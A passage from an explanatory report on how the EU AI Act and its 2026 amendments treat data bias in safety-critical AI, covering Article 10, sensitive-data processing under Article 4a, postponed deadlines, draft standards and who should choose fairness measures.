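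Providers must also examine their data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Waller quotes this duty beside EASA's own ethics objectives in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The duty emphasises systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as when a refused loan damages an applicant's credit record. Providers must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce the biases they identify.

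The health and safety part matters for systems in this field because it does not depend on discrimination law. A high miss rate for patients with an unusual body shape could count as a health and safety problem even if no law protects those patients as a group.

Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data, including labels, measure and represent. Under such a rule, the makers of the US hospital algorithm would have had to write down that they assumed health costs reflected medical need. That would not have corrected the algorithm, but it would have given a reviewer a specific claim to check.

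The Act sets no general fairness measure or threshold. However, the technical documentation for a high-risk system must give its accuracy for the groups on whom the provider intends it to be used, and describe the metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts. Providers choose these metrics. A provider who reports only accuracy could hide a high miss rate from a casual reader, because accuracy also counts the healthy people whom the system correctly clears. In group B of the screening example, accuracy is 86% (14 true cases found and 72 people correctly cleared), although the component misses 30% of true cases.

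### Which systems the Act covers

Article 10 does not apply directly to every safety function. Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two lists. Section A includes the laws on medical devices, so an X-ray classifier that needs an outside assessment under those laws must also comply with Article 10. Section B includes the laws on aviation and motor vehicles. High-risk systems in these products follow their own sector's rules, which are due to incorporate requirements corresponding to the Act's. Article 10 therefore does not directly cover the age gap in pedestrian detection, which will be subject to an equivalent requirement only once EU vehicle rules include one.

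The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, also narrows what counts as a "safety component". The component's intended purpose, as determined by the provider, must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Functions that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance do not qualify. For example, a lift camera that detects people has a safety function if its purpose is to stop the doors from closing on someone, but not if its purpose is to send lifts to crowded floors. The distinction is sensible, since failing to detect a child has very different consequences in the two cases, but it makes the classification depend on how the provider describes the product.

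In a separate dispute while the amendments were under discussion, CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wanted the AI Act's requirements for representative, high-quality data to keep applying to medical devices. It argued that only the Act specifically addresses the risk of harm from AI failures and biases. The final regulation keeps the medical device laws in Section A and allows the Commission to limit duties under the Act where a law in that section already gives equivalent protection. If CPME is right that the device laws contain no equivalent on bias, the Commission has no basis for limiting the Act's duties on bias for medical devices.

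### Sensitive data and later deadlines

To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a tester has to know people's ethnicity. EU data protection law treats data on ethnicity, health and some other characteristics as special categories and restricts their use. Age and sex are not special categories, so these restrictions do not apply to a carmaker's use of age data to compare error rates for children and adults.

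The original Article 10 allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments move this permission to a new Article 4a. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* permits this processing only "to the extent strictly necessary" and with safeguards for people's rights. The European Parliament and Council extended the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Their example is software that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias could exclude some groups from public services.

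The extension could help with the problem Yang and colleagues found, in which X-ray networks that seemed fair at one hospital were unfair at another. A hospital that buys such a network is a deployer, so it can now rely on Article 4a to check the network's performance by ethnicity on its own patients. But the article does not require such checks, and a small hospital may still have too few patients in each group for a reliable check.

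The same safeguards apply as before. A provider must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers should be able to show this for many fairness tests, because a generator trained on few people from a group may imitate them badly. The provider must also delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects privacy but makes later verification harder. A company that closes a gap between ethnic groups and then deletes the ethnicity records will have to collect them again to check whether its next version has reopened the gap.

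The amendments also postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, move from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, move from August 2027 to August 2028. Article 4a applies earlier so that providers can look for bias before the main duties begin.

Providers and governments will also be able to test more systems in real conditions before approval. This option now covers AI in products on both Annex I lists, although for Section B products each country has to decide whether to allow it and set detailed safeguards. Such tests could measure how complete cars respond to different people, which tests on image datasets cannot do.

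### The missing standards

The European Parliament and Council gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the amendments. The Act states duties in general terms and relies on these standards for the detail. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system of a provider who follows it complies with the duties the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity.

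Two drafts from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC matter most here: prEN 18283, on managing bias in AI systems, and prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets. Draft standards give no presumption of conformity, so a provider preparing for 2027 or 2028 can use them as a guide but has to justify its own interpretation of "sufficiently representative".

A finished standard might not specify which measure to use either. An earlier international report on bias in AI, *ISO/IEC TR 24027* (2021), describes several group measures, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but sets no pass marks. A European standard that took the same approach would make providers' reports easier to compare but would not determine which systems are acceptable.

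The amendments also call for further standards to help companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law. These could be more specific, because a standard for a single type of product can take account of its particular risks.

| Document | Status | Requirement for data | Measure for comparing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper by Delseny and colleagues | Research by engineers | Representative, with a dispute over which datasets | None |
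| Concept paper by EASA | Guidance | All three datasets complete and representative | None in the bias objective |
| *ISO/PAS 8800* | Voluntary specification | Requirements derived from vehicle safety | None |
| FDA draft guidance | Non-binding recommendations | Representative of intended patients | Performance by subgroup |
| AI Act | Law | All three datasets "sufficiently representative" | Accuracy by group, plus metrics the provider chooses |

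### Should providers choose the measure?

The mathematical results give lawmakers a good reason not to impose one fairness measure on every product. A perfect screening component can fail demographic parity, equalized odds does not apply to pedestrian detectors, and equal error rates usually conflict with equal precision.

Suitable limits also depend on risk, which is why the maximum miss rate had to be lower for children than for adults in the earlier example of dangerous encounters with cars. A legislature is poorly placed to calculate such limits for every type of product, and would need to recalculate them as sensors and brakes improved. Providers know their systems better and can respond faster.

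The case against is that a provider who can choose the measure after seeing the results will be tempted to report one that the system passes, such as demographic parity in the screening example. The provider can also choose which groups to compare, where to set the decision threshold, and whether to express a gap as a ratio or a difference. With five ways of grouping people and four measures, it has 20 comparisons to choose from, even before it varies the threshold.

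Market pressure is unlikely to correct this. The people at risk from a pedestrian detector are mostly not the car's buyers, and patients rarely choose the software that analyzes their X-rays. Even a system's users may prefer a less fair setting, as some British police forces did when a higher face-recognition threshold gave them fewer potential suspects.

An assessor also needs a fairness measure and a limit to check against. If the law leaves both open, two companies can sell detectors with very different miss rates for children and both claim to comply. The assessor could ask for supporting information, such as the Data Bias Profile of Ceccon and colleagues, but that has no thresholds either.

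One rule cannot serve every product, given the argument from mathematics and risk, but a regulator or standards body could still choose a measure for one type of product rather than leave the choice to each company. It could, for example, limit each group's miss rate for pedestrian detectors and let manufacturers decide how to meet the limit. Aviation already works this way for equipment failures. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours, and designers choose the technology.

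Agreeing on a numerical limit would be harder for fairness, because regulators have little data on how many injuries missed detections cause in each group. Until they have more, they could at least require providers to state the measure, the groups and the limit before testing begins. EASA already recommends a similar precaution for representativeness: developers should set their requirements before choosing a statistical test, so that they do not pick a test to justify the data they already have.
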